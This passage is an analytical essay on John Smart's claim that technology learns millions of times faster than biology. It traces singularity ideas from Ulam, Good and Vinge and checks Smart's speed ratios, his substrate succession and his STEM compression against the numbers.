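# The claim that technology learns millions of times faster than biology, and what it implies for a singularity

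## What is a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast, or produces minds so much more capable than human ones, that human life cannot go on in its familiar form. The idea dates from the 1950s. People who take it seriously disagree about what would cause a singularity, how quickly it would unfold and whether anyone could foresee what would follow.

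One argument for expecting a singularity is based on the speed of hardware. Electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than nerve cells fire, and some futurists infer that electronic systems can also learn and evolve millions of times faster than living things. Its main proponent is John Smart, a systems theorist who started the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999, according to Edge's *John Smart* profile. He also founded the nonprofit that became the Acceleration Studies Foundation, which treats accelerating change as a process that has run throughout the history of the universe.

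### From Ulam to Vinge

Accounts of the word usually start with *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary that Ulam (1958) wrote for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* about his friend, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the future. They discussed how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam was summarizing, and did not quote von Neumann, date the conversation or mention intelligent machines. In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero, and two mathematicians would have had that meaning in mind. Ulam added that von Neumann projected his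 knowledge of history forward by "a sort of analytic continuation", with mixed results. He foresaw much of the Second World War correctly, but then expected another calamity almost at once, which did not come.

The argument that machines could bring about a singularity goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough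 to tell them how to control it.

By definition, the first machine can design better machines than its makers can, but the second machine may not improve on the first by as much as the first improved on people. If the improvements kept shrinking, progress would eventually stall. Good was also wrong about the timing, as he thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

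Raw hardware speed played a limited part in Irving John Good's reasoning. He expected computers to send pulses at about a million times the brain's rate. Yet in a passage reprinted in *All quotes from Irving John Good*, on organism.earth, he judged that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", performing many operations at once. He thought the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and in his own summary of the paper, he declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

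Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later expanded Good's loop into three separate loops, which improve AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while the chip production loop requires building new factories. Software improvements alone might be enough for an explosion, or it might need all three.

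Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term with *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he named four routes: computers that become intelligent, large networks that become intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

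Vinge read Ulam's sentence as a remark about ordinary progress, whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He credited Good with the idea of a runaway process but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Vinge added that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were meeting "an opaque wall across the future", because writers cannot portray the plans of minds much greater than their own. Broderick (2012) complains that later authors often deny Vinge due priority by citing only the von Neumann conversation and Good.

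### Three ideas under one name

By 2010 the word had so many uses that Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, could list nine. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found writers using it for:

- accelerating change
- technology that speeds up its own improvement
- an intelligence explosion
- the arrival of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
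- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthuman society
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- the inflexion point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow
- progress that becomes infinite in a finite time

Some of these meanings are closely related, but others are nearly opposite. When the word refers to an inflexion point, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress. Critics still often dismiss the whole subject because infinities are unphysical.

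Most of the discussion falls into three groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and the prediction horizon. Yudkowsky (2007) described much the same three schools of thought. In his account, the accelerating change school makes a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate what is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can extend. The strong claim is hard to reconcile with Vinge's opaque wall, because if the curves are reliable enough to extend, forecasters can predict much of the future.

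An imaginary computer chip industry shows that each of the three ideas can apply without the other two. Suppose first that engineers double chip performance every two years for half a century. Change accelerates, but no machine improves itself, and anyone can forecast the next decade's performance from a graph. Now suppose that a program designs the chips on which it runs, and that each version designs a better successor, with gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The program improves itself for ever, but its progress slows predictably, and it never becomes much more than a fifth better than it was at the start. Finally, suppose that chip performance stands still and no program designs anything, but chip prices swing so erratically that nobody can forecast them a year ahead. Sandberg describes a model of this sort by Kay Hamacher, in which supply and demand keep readjusting and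 small errors in the starting figures can grow exponentially. Prediction can therefore fail without any progress, although Vinge's wall would hide far more than prices.

Sandberg classes Smart, along with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, under accelerating change. A long record of computers getting faster and faster would support that idea, but it would not show whether a machine can redesign itself to great effect or whether the future is unknowable.

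### Growth that never reaches infinity, and growth that does

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. It always takes the same time to double, and its value is finite at every future date. Exponential growth is therefore not explosive, though people often use "exponential" to mean that.

Growth reaches infinity at a finite date when its percentage rate rises fast enough as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, the rate doubles each time the quantity doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 50 years, the next takes 25, the one after that takes 12.5, and the infinite series of doublings takes 100 years in total. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In the table, both kinds of growth start at 1 and first double after 50 years.

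| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | no finite value |

For the first 50 years, an observer with rough data would struggle to tell the exponential curve from the hyperbolic one, but only the hyperbolic curve singles out a date. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere if the axis is rescaled, so a forecaster who expects exponential progress and names a year for the singularity must be using some other criterion, such as when machines overtake people. Overtaking does not require acceleration. If human ability stays at 100 and machine ability climbs from 10 by one point a year, machines pass people after 90 years of steady progress, which Sandberg calls a linear singularity.

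The best-known hyperbolic forecast is of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 population estimates spanning about 2,000 years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they reasoned that a larger human population can grow faster because people communicate and cooperate, whereas a larger colony of animals would run short of food. The curve went to infinity on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not believe this literally; Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he used the equation as an attention-getting way to illustrate a problem.

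The population is now about 8.3 billion. According to the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen, cited in the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, the growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just as von Foerster's description of it appeared. The population stayed near his curve for some time afterwards. Sandberg dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to 1970, and IBTimes UK to around 1993. Still, the curve's fit to earlier centuries was not a coincidence. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined population growth with data up to 2023 and found a hyperbolic phase that began around 1700 and points to a singularity in 2030.

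A hyperbolic curve can therefore describe the past well and still fail as it nears the date when it reaches infinity. Sandberg argues that such a model can still be useful, just as theories of gravity are useful despite their infinities. The infinity marks the point where the model stops applying because a factor its author left out takes over. For population, that factor was falling birth rates. For technology, it might be a limit on resources or a transition to a new kind of growth.

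### Speed, learning and change

Smart's argument concerns what happens when learning moves from one *substrate* to another. A substrate is a physical medium that holds information and allows it to vary and undergo selection. Examples include genes, neurons, human culture and electronic circuits. *Evolutionary learning* means gaining useful information by producing variants, testing them and keeping those that work. Bacteria do this when a mutation for antibiotic resistance spreads through a colony. A programmer does it on purpose by making many slightly different chess programs, playing them against one another and copying the winners.

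*Raw speed* is how fast a substrate carries signals or performs single operations. *Learning rate* here means how much useful competence a system gains per unit of time, not the machine learning setting that controls the size of each adjustment during training. The two can differ enormously. A circuit that switches ten million times faster than a neuron won't necessarily master chess ten million times sooner, because that also depends on how much work the system does at once and how many games it needs.

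Raw speed affects how quickly a system learns but does not determine it alone, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that a brain applies a million neurons at once to a chess position, while the circuit performs one operation at a time. The circuit's speed advantage then falls from a factor of ten million to a factor of ten. If the circuit also needs a thousand times as many practice games as a person, it takes a hundred times longer to reach the same standard. Other assumptions would favour the circuit. If ten thousand copies practised side by side and pooled their results perfectly, they would reach that standard a hundred times sooner than the person.

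The brain does process information in parallel. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* gives the example of a tennis player returning a serve. The moving ball activates many light-sensitive cells in the retina, and circuits working in parallel extract its position, direction and speed within two or three connections between cells. High speed, however, does not guarantee learning. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes an imaginary copy of a brain that runs at the speed of transistors but learns nothing, because its rules are fixed in the wiring.

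Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

The *pace of change* is how fast the economy, or the technology that people use, is changing. It can lag far behind what machines have learned. A program might master chess overnight, but chess clubs, coaches and tournament organisers would take years to decide what to do with it. Vinge similarly thought that, without superhuman intelligence, accelerating technology would produce a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

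## What does the multi-millionfold claim say, and where do its numbers come from?

Smart has been making his claim about the speed of electronic learning since the early 2000s. The multiplier is usually seven or ten million, but the things he compares change from one text to the next.

### How Smart has worded the claim

The idea predates the multi-millionfold figure. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, argued that evolution on Earth had moved from atoms and molecules to genes, neurons, ideas and finally technology, with each substrate needing less space, matter, energy and time than the last to perform a computation. He expected technological change to become "effectively instantaneous" from a human point of view within 20 to 140 years, but he did not estimate how many times faster electronic technology was than biology.

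Smart had a figure by May 2003, when he spoke to about 30 people in a student lounge at Stanford. Chou (2003), who was in the audience, published his notes on the talk as *Understanding the Singularity*. According to the notes, Smart described evolutionary computation, in which a program tries millions of candidate solutions and keeps the best, as "10,000,000 times faster than humans". One example was a winged model on a pole, with electronic muscles, which was flying after three hours. The notes are fragmentary, so the wording may be Chou's own, and he did not record how Smart arrived at the figure.

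*What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004), an unsigned page that Smart's foundation produced for its Accelerating Change 2004 conference, gives the fullest version of the claim. The foundation held that electronic systems had been "self-organizing at the speed of light since Faraday's time". It put their rate of "evolutionary development" at no less than seven million times that of biological information processing, by which it meant the speed of nerve impulses and chemical diffusion between neurons. In the next paragraph it predicted a singularity, again within 20 to 140 years.

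Smart's *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), a chapter in NASA's book *Cosmos and Culture*, puts electronic "thought" at ten million times the speed of biological thought. He also wrote that the world's computers were already learning about the universe as much as ten million times faster than human society, "albeit still in narrow ways and only for intermittent periods", and with human help. In *GF 2045*, a talk in Moscow, Smart (2012) compared computer chips with human brains instead.

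| Year | Source | What is faster | Compared with | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Chou | evolutionary computation | humans | 10 million |
| 2004 | Accelerating Change 2004 | electronic evolutionary development | information processing in the brain | at least 7 million |
| 2009 | *Evo Devo Universe?* | electronic "thought" | biological thought | 10 million |
| 2009 | *Evo Devo Universe?* | computers learning about the universe | human society | up to 10 million |
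| 2012 | Smart | computer chips processing and learning | human brains | up to 10 million |

These comparisons are not interchangeable. A society has billions of brains, plus libraries and laboratories, and learns much that no single person could. If society learned a thousand times as fast as one person, a machine that learned ten million times as fast as society would learn ten billion times as fast as the person. Yet Smart uses the same multiplier for both. The most likely explanation is that he calculated it for one comparison, the speed of signals, and then applied it to the others.

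The speedup is one part of a much larger theory. Smart proposes in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), and again in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), that advanced civilisations everywhere retreat into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, faster and denser forms of computation. His Acceleration Studies Foundation does not treat this theory as settled. In *Articles and Books*, it asks whether the hypotheses in his 2009 chapter are "valid systems models or unsupportable speculation" and says that time will tell.

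### Signal speed

The 2009 chapter contains the inputs for the best-known version of the number. Smart assumes that signals travel at 150 kilometres an hour in and between neurons, and at the speed of light in electronics. These speeds are about 42 and 300 million metres per second, a ratio of 7.2 million, which Smart rounds up to ten million. The same calculation probably explains the "seven million" of 2004, although the foundation did not show how it got that figure.

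The result depends heavily on the choice of nerve fibre. *The Speed of Neurons* (Rennie, 2010) gives common speeds of 10 to 120 metres a second for fibres sheathed in myelin, a fatty insulator, and 5 to 25 for fibres without it. *What is Singularity* (2010), a blog explainer, uses 150 metres a second for the fastest fibres.

| Speed of nerve signal (metres a second) | Ratio to the speed of light |
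|---|---|
| 150 | 2 million |
| 120 | 2.5 million |
| 100 | 3 million |
| 42 (Smart's figure) | 7.2 million |
| 10 | 30 million |
| 5 | 60 million |

Smart's figure for the speed of nerve signals is reasonable, well inside the range for myelinated fibres. His figure for electronic signals is too high. He writes of electrons flowing at the speed of light, but electrons drift along an ordinary copper wire at less than a millimetre a second. The electromagnetic signal is much faster, typically travelling at about half the speed of light along a circuit board and more slowly through the very thin wires inside a chip. Halving the electronic speed reduces the ratio from 7.2 million to 3.6 million, which is still in the millions.

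The time a signal takes also depends on how far it has to travel. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light crosses a 1.5-centimetre chip 30 million times faster. But if the machine fills a data centre 300 metres long, light takes a microsecond to cross it, and the advantage falls to a factor of 1,500. If the machine is split between two sites 6,000 kilometres apart on either side of the Atlantic, a signal between them takes 20 milliseconds, about 13 times as long as a nerve signal takes to cross the brain. A large machine can avoid some of this delay by keeping most of its work local, as brains do, but it can't get the full speed advantage for every message.

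A more basic reason not to infer a learning rate from signal speed is that a telegraph line of the 1850s sent signals vastly faster than any nerve but learned nothing. The foundation dated self-organisation at the speed of light to Faraday's time, in the first half of the nineteenth century. Since then, electronic machines have gone from tapping out Morse code to playing chess. The signal ratio alone cannot explain that progress, because the speed of light sets its upper limit and has not changed.

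### Switching rate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a different comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and a modern processor runs at about 2 gigahertz, or two billion clock ticks a second. Dividing the second figure by the first gives ten million.

This ratio has changed over time because it depends on engineering as well as physical limits. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 ran at 2 megahertz, ten thousand times the neuron's rate. By 2001, engineers had raised clock rates a thousandfold, to 2 gigahertz, by making transistors smaller. Clock rates have risen only slightly since the mid-2000s, largely because chips that switch much faster overheat.

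Both inputs are open to challenge. Two hundred firings a second is near the top of the range for neurons, and the ratio rises to 200 million for a neuron that fires ten times a second. A clock tick is also a much smaller event than the firing of a neuron, which combines signals from thousands of other cells. If a processor needed a thousand ticks to reproduce what one neuron does between firings, the ratio would drop from ten million to ten thousand.

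If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* also uses the figure ten thousand. It claims that superintelligent machines running on existing hardware could probably think at least that many times faster than people. This is a thousandth of Smart's number. It also applies only to the thinking speed of machines that already surpass people, whereas the switching ratio applies to any processor, whether or not it runs anything intelligent.

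Measures of information flow can also produce a ratio of ten million. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A home broadband connection of 100 million bits a second is ten million times faster, but it transmits information without learning from it.

### Generation time

Evolutionary learning needs variants and a way to test them, and in living things the test takes at least a generation. It therefore makes more sense to compare the length of a generation with the time a computer needs to try out a candidate than to compare signals with clock ticks.

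A human generation lasts about 25 years, or 13 million minutes. If a program tests each generation of candidates in one minute, it gets through generations 13 million times faster than people do. Only this calculation compares biological evolution with evolution in software, and its result happens to be close to Smart's. But the result depends almost entirely on which organism and which trial are chosen.

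| Organism and generation time | One-second trial | One-minute trial | One-day trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 25 years | 790 million | 13 million | 9,100 |
| Fruit fly, 10 days | 860,000 | 14,400 | 10 |
| *E. coli* bacterium, 20 minutes | 1,200 | 20 | 0.014 (the computer is 72 times slower) |

*E. coli* can divide about every twenty minutes at its fastest, in good laboratory conditions, and divides more slowly in the gut. Even so, a claim about "biology" ought to cover bacteria, which have been evolving for billions of years and far outnumber people. A computer that takes one minute per trial is twenty times faster than bacteria dividing every twenty minutes, and a computer that must train a new system for a day before testing it is much slower than they are.

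Generation time also doesn't measure how many variants each generation contains. A flask of a billion bacteria tests a billion cells every twenty minutes, while a program that runs a generation of a hundred candidates every minute tests two thousand. Although the program completes twenty times as many generations, the flask tests half a million times as many individuals. Most of the cells are nearly identical, so this count overstates the flask's advantage, but it shows that the number of generations is a poor measure of how much a population learns.

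In *Evo Devo Universe?*, Smart suggests that computers with a ten-millionfold speedup might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in as little as 50 years. He bases the ten million on the speed of nerve signals and the flow of energy through computers, but animals evolved over generations, not at the speed of their nerve signals. Suppose the average animal generation lasted a year and a computer could simulate every animal of a generation, together with its surroundings, in one minute. The speedup would be about 526,000, and the repeat would take 950 years. If the simulation took one second, the repeat would take 16 years. The actual time could therefore be shorter or much longer than 50 years, depending on how fast computers can simulate a living world, which can't be calculated from signal speeds. Smart also says that experiments in simulation would have to be a useful proxy for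 experiments in physical space.

### Energy flow

Smart also derives a factor of ten million from energy flow. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calculates how much free energy, meaning energy available to do work, passes through each gram of a system every second, a quantity he calls Phi. Smart interprets Phi as a system's capacity for learning and writes that computers exceed human culture by seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten million.

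Chaisson's figures, as Smart reproduces them, give a smaller number. In ergs per second per gram, a Pentium II chip of the 1990s has a Phi of 10<sup>11</sup> and modern society has 5 × 10<sup>5</sup>, so the chip's Phi is 200,000 times higher. Smart gets ten million by using a future autonomous computer, which he puts at 10<sup>12</sup>, and rounding society down to 10<sup>5</sup>. Elsewhere in the chapter he puts society at 10<sup>7</sup>, which reduces the future computer's lead to a factor of 100,000. At a speedup of 200,000, repeating 500 million years of evolution would take 2,500 years.

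He also argues that future computers would be about as far ahead of society as society is ahead of plants, so people would seem as immobile to machines as plants seem to people. By Chaisson's figures, society is ahead of plants by a factor of about 560, far less than 200,000.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, Phi would not measure how fast something learns. Chaisson gives modern engines values of up to 10<sup>8</sup>, which is 200 times the figure for society and more than 600 times the figure for a human brain. A jet engine has a high Phi because it burns a lot of fuel for its weight, but it does not learn. If engineers redesigned a chip to do the same computations on half the power without changing its weight, its Phi would halve, but it would learn just as fast.

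### What Vinge and Kurzweil compared

Vinge's multiplier is much smaller and has a different basis. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could, because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something without trying it. For example, a person can work out that a bridge will collapse without building it. Natural selection has to test each design on a living organism, which dies if the design fails.

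The gain that Vinge described came from a better way of searching rather than quicker signals, since human neurons are not thousands of times faster than those of other mammals. This counts against explaining learning speeds by raw speed alone, though Smart could fairly answer that moving from genes to brains and then to culture was itself a change of substrate.

Vinge expected hardware to add a second speedup to the first. In a 1998 debate, the economist Robin Hanson complained that when he and Max More questioned Vinge's timing, Vinge merely referred More to an earlier reply to Bostrom. Part of that reply survives in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Vinge wrote that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than their "internal, biological 'hardware'", and he thought it plausible that the resulting speedup would look like "Verticality",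 a line going almost straight up. These simulations were of the consequences of an action, which is closer to learning than carrying a signal is.

In 2000, Kurzweil claimed that technology evolves at least a million times faster than the human species does. Taken literally, this means that a year of technological change equals at least a million years of human evolution. It is hard to see how anyone could check this, because there is no common unit for measuring changes in jaws and changes in telephones. The comparison makes more sense within Kurzweil's own theory. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* treats technological evolution as a continuation of biological evolution, so he can compare the speed of a single process at two stages.

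Kurzweil's explanation also differs from Smart's. He argues that as a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and its rate of growth rises. The speedup therefore depends on investment and would stall if the money ran out. His figure of a million describes the pace of change, so it could hold even if electronics ran no faster than neurons, given enough engineers.

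### What "intrinsic" adds

A diagram in Smart's 2009 chapter compares the "intrinsic learning rates" of plants, human society and future AI, and he writes that such leaps between substrates are "apparently built into the developmental physics of our universe". An intrinsic speedup would not depend on the designers' skill. Any electronic learner would have it, even a badly designed one, and no amount of schooling or training would let people catch up.

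For one kind of comparison, this is plainly true. If the same learning program runs on two processors, and one has a thousand times the clock rate of the other, with memory to match, it will reach any given level of skill a thousand times sooner. The two machines go through identical steps. A brain and a computer do not, so the comparison between them needs a second term:

learning speedup = raw speedup × (steps the brain needs ÷ steps the computer needs)

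Here a step is one operation in a sequence, such as a neuron firing or a clock tick. With a raw speedup of ten million, a computer that needs ten thousand times as many steps as the brain learns only a thousand times faster. With enough extra steps it learns more slowly than the brain, like the chess-playing circuit. Physics limits the raw speedup, while the number of steps depends on the learning method, which people currently choose. The claim therefore depends on the designers' skill, although it was supposed not to.

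Some people who discussed the singularity in the 1990s saw the gap. A contributor to a 1998 mailing-list thread, *Re: The Singularity*, also used a speeded-up dog to make Vinge's point, and complained that hardware had got far ahead of software. He suggested that somebody estimate how many machine cycles would be equivalent to all of evolution from the earliest microbes to human beings, which is the right sort of number to ask for because it is a count of steps. *What is Singularity*, the blog explainer that used 150 metres a second, also plays down its own ratio, describing faster intelligence as probably unimportant compared with better intelligence.

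Defenders of Smart's position have a good reply. Brains exist, so there is at least one physical method of learning what people learn in the number of steps people need. If engineers or evolving programs can eventually match that method in electronics, the second term will stop being a handicap, and machines will learn faster by the raw speedup, minus whatever is lost in imitating neurons with transistors. The foundation claimed in 2004 that every generation of computers had been more biologically inspired than the one before. On this reading, the intrinsic speedup is a potential that electronics has and brains lack, and today's machines may have realised only a little of it. This claim is more defensible than the one about present-day chips, but it depends on a large condition, that electronics can match the brain's method of learning.

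### The argument step by step

Smart does not set out his argument as a list of premises. Reconstructed from the texts of 2004 and 2009, it goes like this:

1. Electronic circuits carry signals and switch millions of times faster than neurons do. *The numbers support this.*
2. The advantage comes from the physics of the two substrates, so it will last. *The numbers support this in part: the speed of light is fixed, but clock rates took decades of engineering.*
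3. Learning by variation and selection can run at the speed of the substrate, without waiting for slower events outside it. *The numbers do not support this by themselves.*
4. An electronic learner does not need vastly more steps than a living one to gain the same competence. *The numbers do not support this by themselves.*
5. Electronic systems can therefore learn millions of times faster than living ones. *This follows if the first four premises are true.*
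6. Computers will come to improve themselves across a wide range of tasks, without depending on people at each stage. *The numbers do not support this by themselves.*
7. What computers learn will change the economy, and the technology that people use, nearly as fast as they learn it. *The numbers do not support this by themselves.*
8. The pace of change will therefore become so fast that people experience it as instantaneous, which is a singularity. *This follows only if all the premises above are true.*

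The ratios of signal speed and switching rate are relevant only to the first two premises. A ratio of generation times appears more useful because it compares trials with trials, but anyone who calculates it has to assume a length for the computer's trial. Choosing one minute assumes that a minute is long enough for a useful test, which is most of the third premise.

Smart openly assumes that computers will improve themselves. He wrote in 2009 that computers depended on human manufacturers and customers in every upgrade cycle, and that they could use their speed generally and continuously only if they came to provide for, repair and evolve themselves. This is a serious answer to the objection that fast chips have been around for decades without a singularity, because if people are the slow part of the cycle, fast chips will make little difference until people are out of it.

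Smart gives less attention to the premise about the economy, and his comparison with plants shows why it needs more. To a mind running ten million times faster than a person's, a word that takes one second to speak would last 116 days. People would seem almost motionless, as Smart describes, but a delivery van or a chemical reaction would seem just as slow. An hour-long experiment would last more than a thousand years of the mind's time.

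## Why does John Smart expect each new medium to learn faster than the last?

In his 2009 chapter in *Cosmos and Culture*, Smart argues that the universe develops through stages, much as an embryo does, and that each stage processes information faster and in less space than the one before. He thinks this explains why brains came after genes and why something should come after brains. Signal speeds might explain why electronics is faster than nerves, but they don't explain this order. If Smart is right, any planet with intelligent life will sooner or later produce something like electronics, which will outpace its makers.

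### The succession of substrates

Smart lists five substrates: physics, chemistry, biology, society and technology. He puts "astro" in front of each name because he expects the same series on other Earth-like planets. Each substrate grows out of the previous one and mostly does not compete with it. For example, people with computers still have brains that depend on genes.

Two mechanisms in the chapter could make a later substrate learn faster, even without faster signals. More intelligent creatures choose their experiments better, because they can simulate the results first. They also leave traces in their surroundings of what they have learned, which biologists call stigmergy. Termites build on one another's mounds, and people inherit roads, laws and libraries, so each generation starts further ahead.

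Smart's list of substrates has changed. According to Chou's notes on the 2003 Stanford talk, Smart counted eight, from "galactic-subatomic" to "AI-hyperconscious". In an essay for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, Smart (2026) describes six networks at the leading edge of life: chemical and genetic networks, complex cells, multicellular bodies, nervous systems, human culture with its technology, and now self-improving AI. He claims each transition produced a network with "orders of magnitude more speed, complexity and adaptiveness".

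The claim about speed fails for at least two of these transitions if speed means generation time. Baker's yeast, which has complex cells, takes about 90 minutes to divide, while *E. coli* can divide in 20. Multicellular animals take days or years to reproduce. Smart could reply that larger organisms do more with each generation, and that nervous systems later made animals very quick to learn. But then the series shows growing complexity, with large gains in speed at some steps and losses at others, which gives less reason to expect a large gain at the next step.

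### Evolution, development and the embryo

Smart borrows from biology a distinction between *evolutionary processes*, which branch unpredictably and produce variety through trial and error, and *developmental processes*, which predictably lead different starting points to the same result. Identical twins show both. Their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ, but they look alike and mature at similar rates. Most biologists treat natural selection as the core of evolution, but Smart treats it as a product of evolution and development together.

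Smart's best evidence for development outside the embryo is convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at the same solution. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected many examples, including eyes and jointed limbs. Anything that swims fast needs a streamlined shape, whatever its ancestry, because water resists other shapes more. Smart therefore expects life on a second Earth to produce many of the same forms, although most details would differ.

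Convergence supports some steps of his series much better than others. Eyes evolved many times, which suggests they were likely to appear. As far as anyone knows, complex cells with a nucleus arose only once on Earth, and so did a species with full language and advanced technology. We can't tell from the record whether an event that happened once was inevitable or a fluke.

A more basic problem with the embryo analogy is that an embryo follows a predictable path because selection shaped its genes over many earlier generations, while a universe has no obvious ancestors. Smart accepts this and responds by adopting *cosmological natural selection*, the physicist Lee Smolin's hypothesis that each black hole gives birth to a new universe with slightly different physical constants. Universes that make many black holes leave many descendants, so constants that favour black holes become common. By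 the mid-1990s, Smolin's team had tested 8 of about 20 constants in simple simulations and found that our universe appeared to have values suited to producing black holes and complex life. Smart also thinks that intelligence helps universes reproduce.

Nobody has observed a black hole producing a universe. Smart cites the philosopher Rüdiger Vaas, who says that simulating changes in the laws of physics, as well as in the constants, is at present "beyond any possibility of scientific investigation". Smart calls his own hypothesis "a self-selected and suspicious fantasy that must be held at arms length" until someone can evaluate it more objectively.

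There is also only one universe to observe, and one planet known to have life. A biologist can tell which features of a chick embryo are developmental by comparing thousands of eggs, but nobody can compare planets that way. Even if the path from molecules to computers were an accident that happened on one planet in a trillion, the people on that planet would look back and see an unbroken climb towards themselves. Smart replies that this selection bias exists but misleads only about accidental processes, and that a developing universe would reliably produce observers. His reply assumes that the universe develops, which is the point in dispute. He also suggests testing convergence in long experiments, such as Richard Lenski's with *E. coli*. This is more useful, though bacteria in flasks can't show whether brains tend to lead to computers.

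When Smart defended the analogy on the website Centauri Dreams in 2021, he argued that development makes living things more stable, noting that adults are more predictable than children. A reader objected that culture trains adults to behave alike, and that adults seem robust only because defective embryos have already died. Smart answered that even old people with few social ties settle into routines, and that mature bodies regulate themselves better than embryos do. He admitted that he didn't know whether better regulation or greater tolerance of errors mattered more. His answer works reasonably well for organisms, but old people's stable habits are weak evidence about the future of a galaxy.

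### The 95/5 rule

Smart proposes that about 95 per cent of the processes that create and control a complex system are evolutionary, meaning local and unpredictable, and that the other 5 per cent are developmental. For example, he suggests that the slime mould *Dictyostelium* uses perhaps 2 to 3 per cent of its 13,000 genes as a toolkit for building its body. In a growing organ, a biologist could predict the destinations of only a small fraction of cells.

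Smart offers the percentages tentatively and says he doesn't know why the rule holds. He suggests that development may need less information, or that scientists may find evolutionary processes easier to see and count. In the second case, the rule would reflect what scientists notice as much as how the systems work.

The percentages also refer to different things, genes in one case and cells in another. Neither measures control, since a handful of genes can determine where a whole limb grows. In 2026, Smart restated the rule as a ratio of roughly 20 to 1 between decentralised and centralised control in healthy complex systems "at all scales". There is no agreed measure of control that applies to both a cell and an economy, so the ratio is hard to check.

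Smart uses the rule to explain why nobody has discovered laws of progress. If only 5 per cent of history is predictable, the other 95 per cent will easily hide it. This may be true, but the same reasoning can excuse almost any failed forecast, because a forecaster can call the successes "development" and the failures "evolution". The theory is testable only if it names the developmental trends in advance.

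### STEM compression

Smart is firmest about a trend he calls *STEM compression*, where STEM stands for space, time, energy and matter. He argues that the leading complex systems become denser in all four and need less of each for a given computation.

Smart describes the compression of space as the most complex activity moving into ever smaller places. Matter once filled the universe fairly evenly. Complexity then built up in galaxies, around certain stars, on the surfaces of certain planets, in cities and, he expects, in computers. In time compression, new stages arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, though this pattern depends on which events one counts as stages. His examples of matter compression include the tight folding of DNA in complex cells and the shrinking of electronic components.

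For energy, he points to the forces that hold information in place in each medium. Nuclear forces bind the particles in an atom's core, and much weaker chemical bonds hold molecules together. Brains store information by adjusting the connections between cells, which involves still weaker forces. In his table, computers use even weaker forces to control the flow of electrons.

Weaker forces do not necessarily make computation more energy-efficient, however. A cell uses roughly one electronvolt of energy to add a letter to a strand of DNA, while a transistor in a modern chip uses hundreds to switch once. By this comparison, electronics is less efficient than a mechanism that life developed billions of years earlier. Smart could fairly object that copying a letter and switching a transistor are different computations. But comparing efficiency across substrates requires a standard computation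 that every substrate performs, and he does not supply one. He acknowledges the gap, writing that models of STEM compression need to become "much more quantifiable and predictive across the substrate levels".

Density and efficiency can also conflict, since a more efficient chip running at the same speed has less energy flowing through each gram. Smart counts an increase in either as compression, so few improvements would be evidence against his view.

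### Why limits on one substrate do not stop the series

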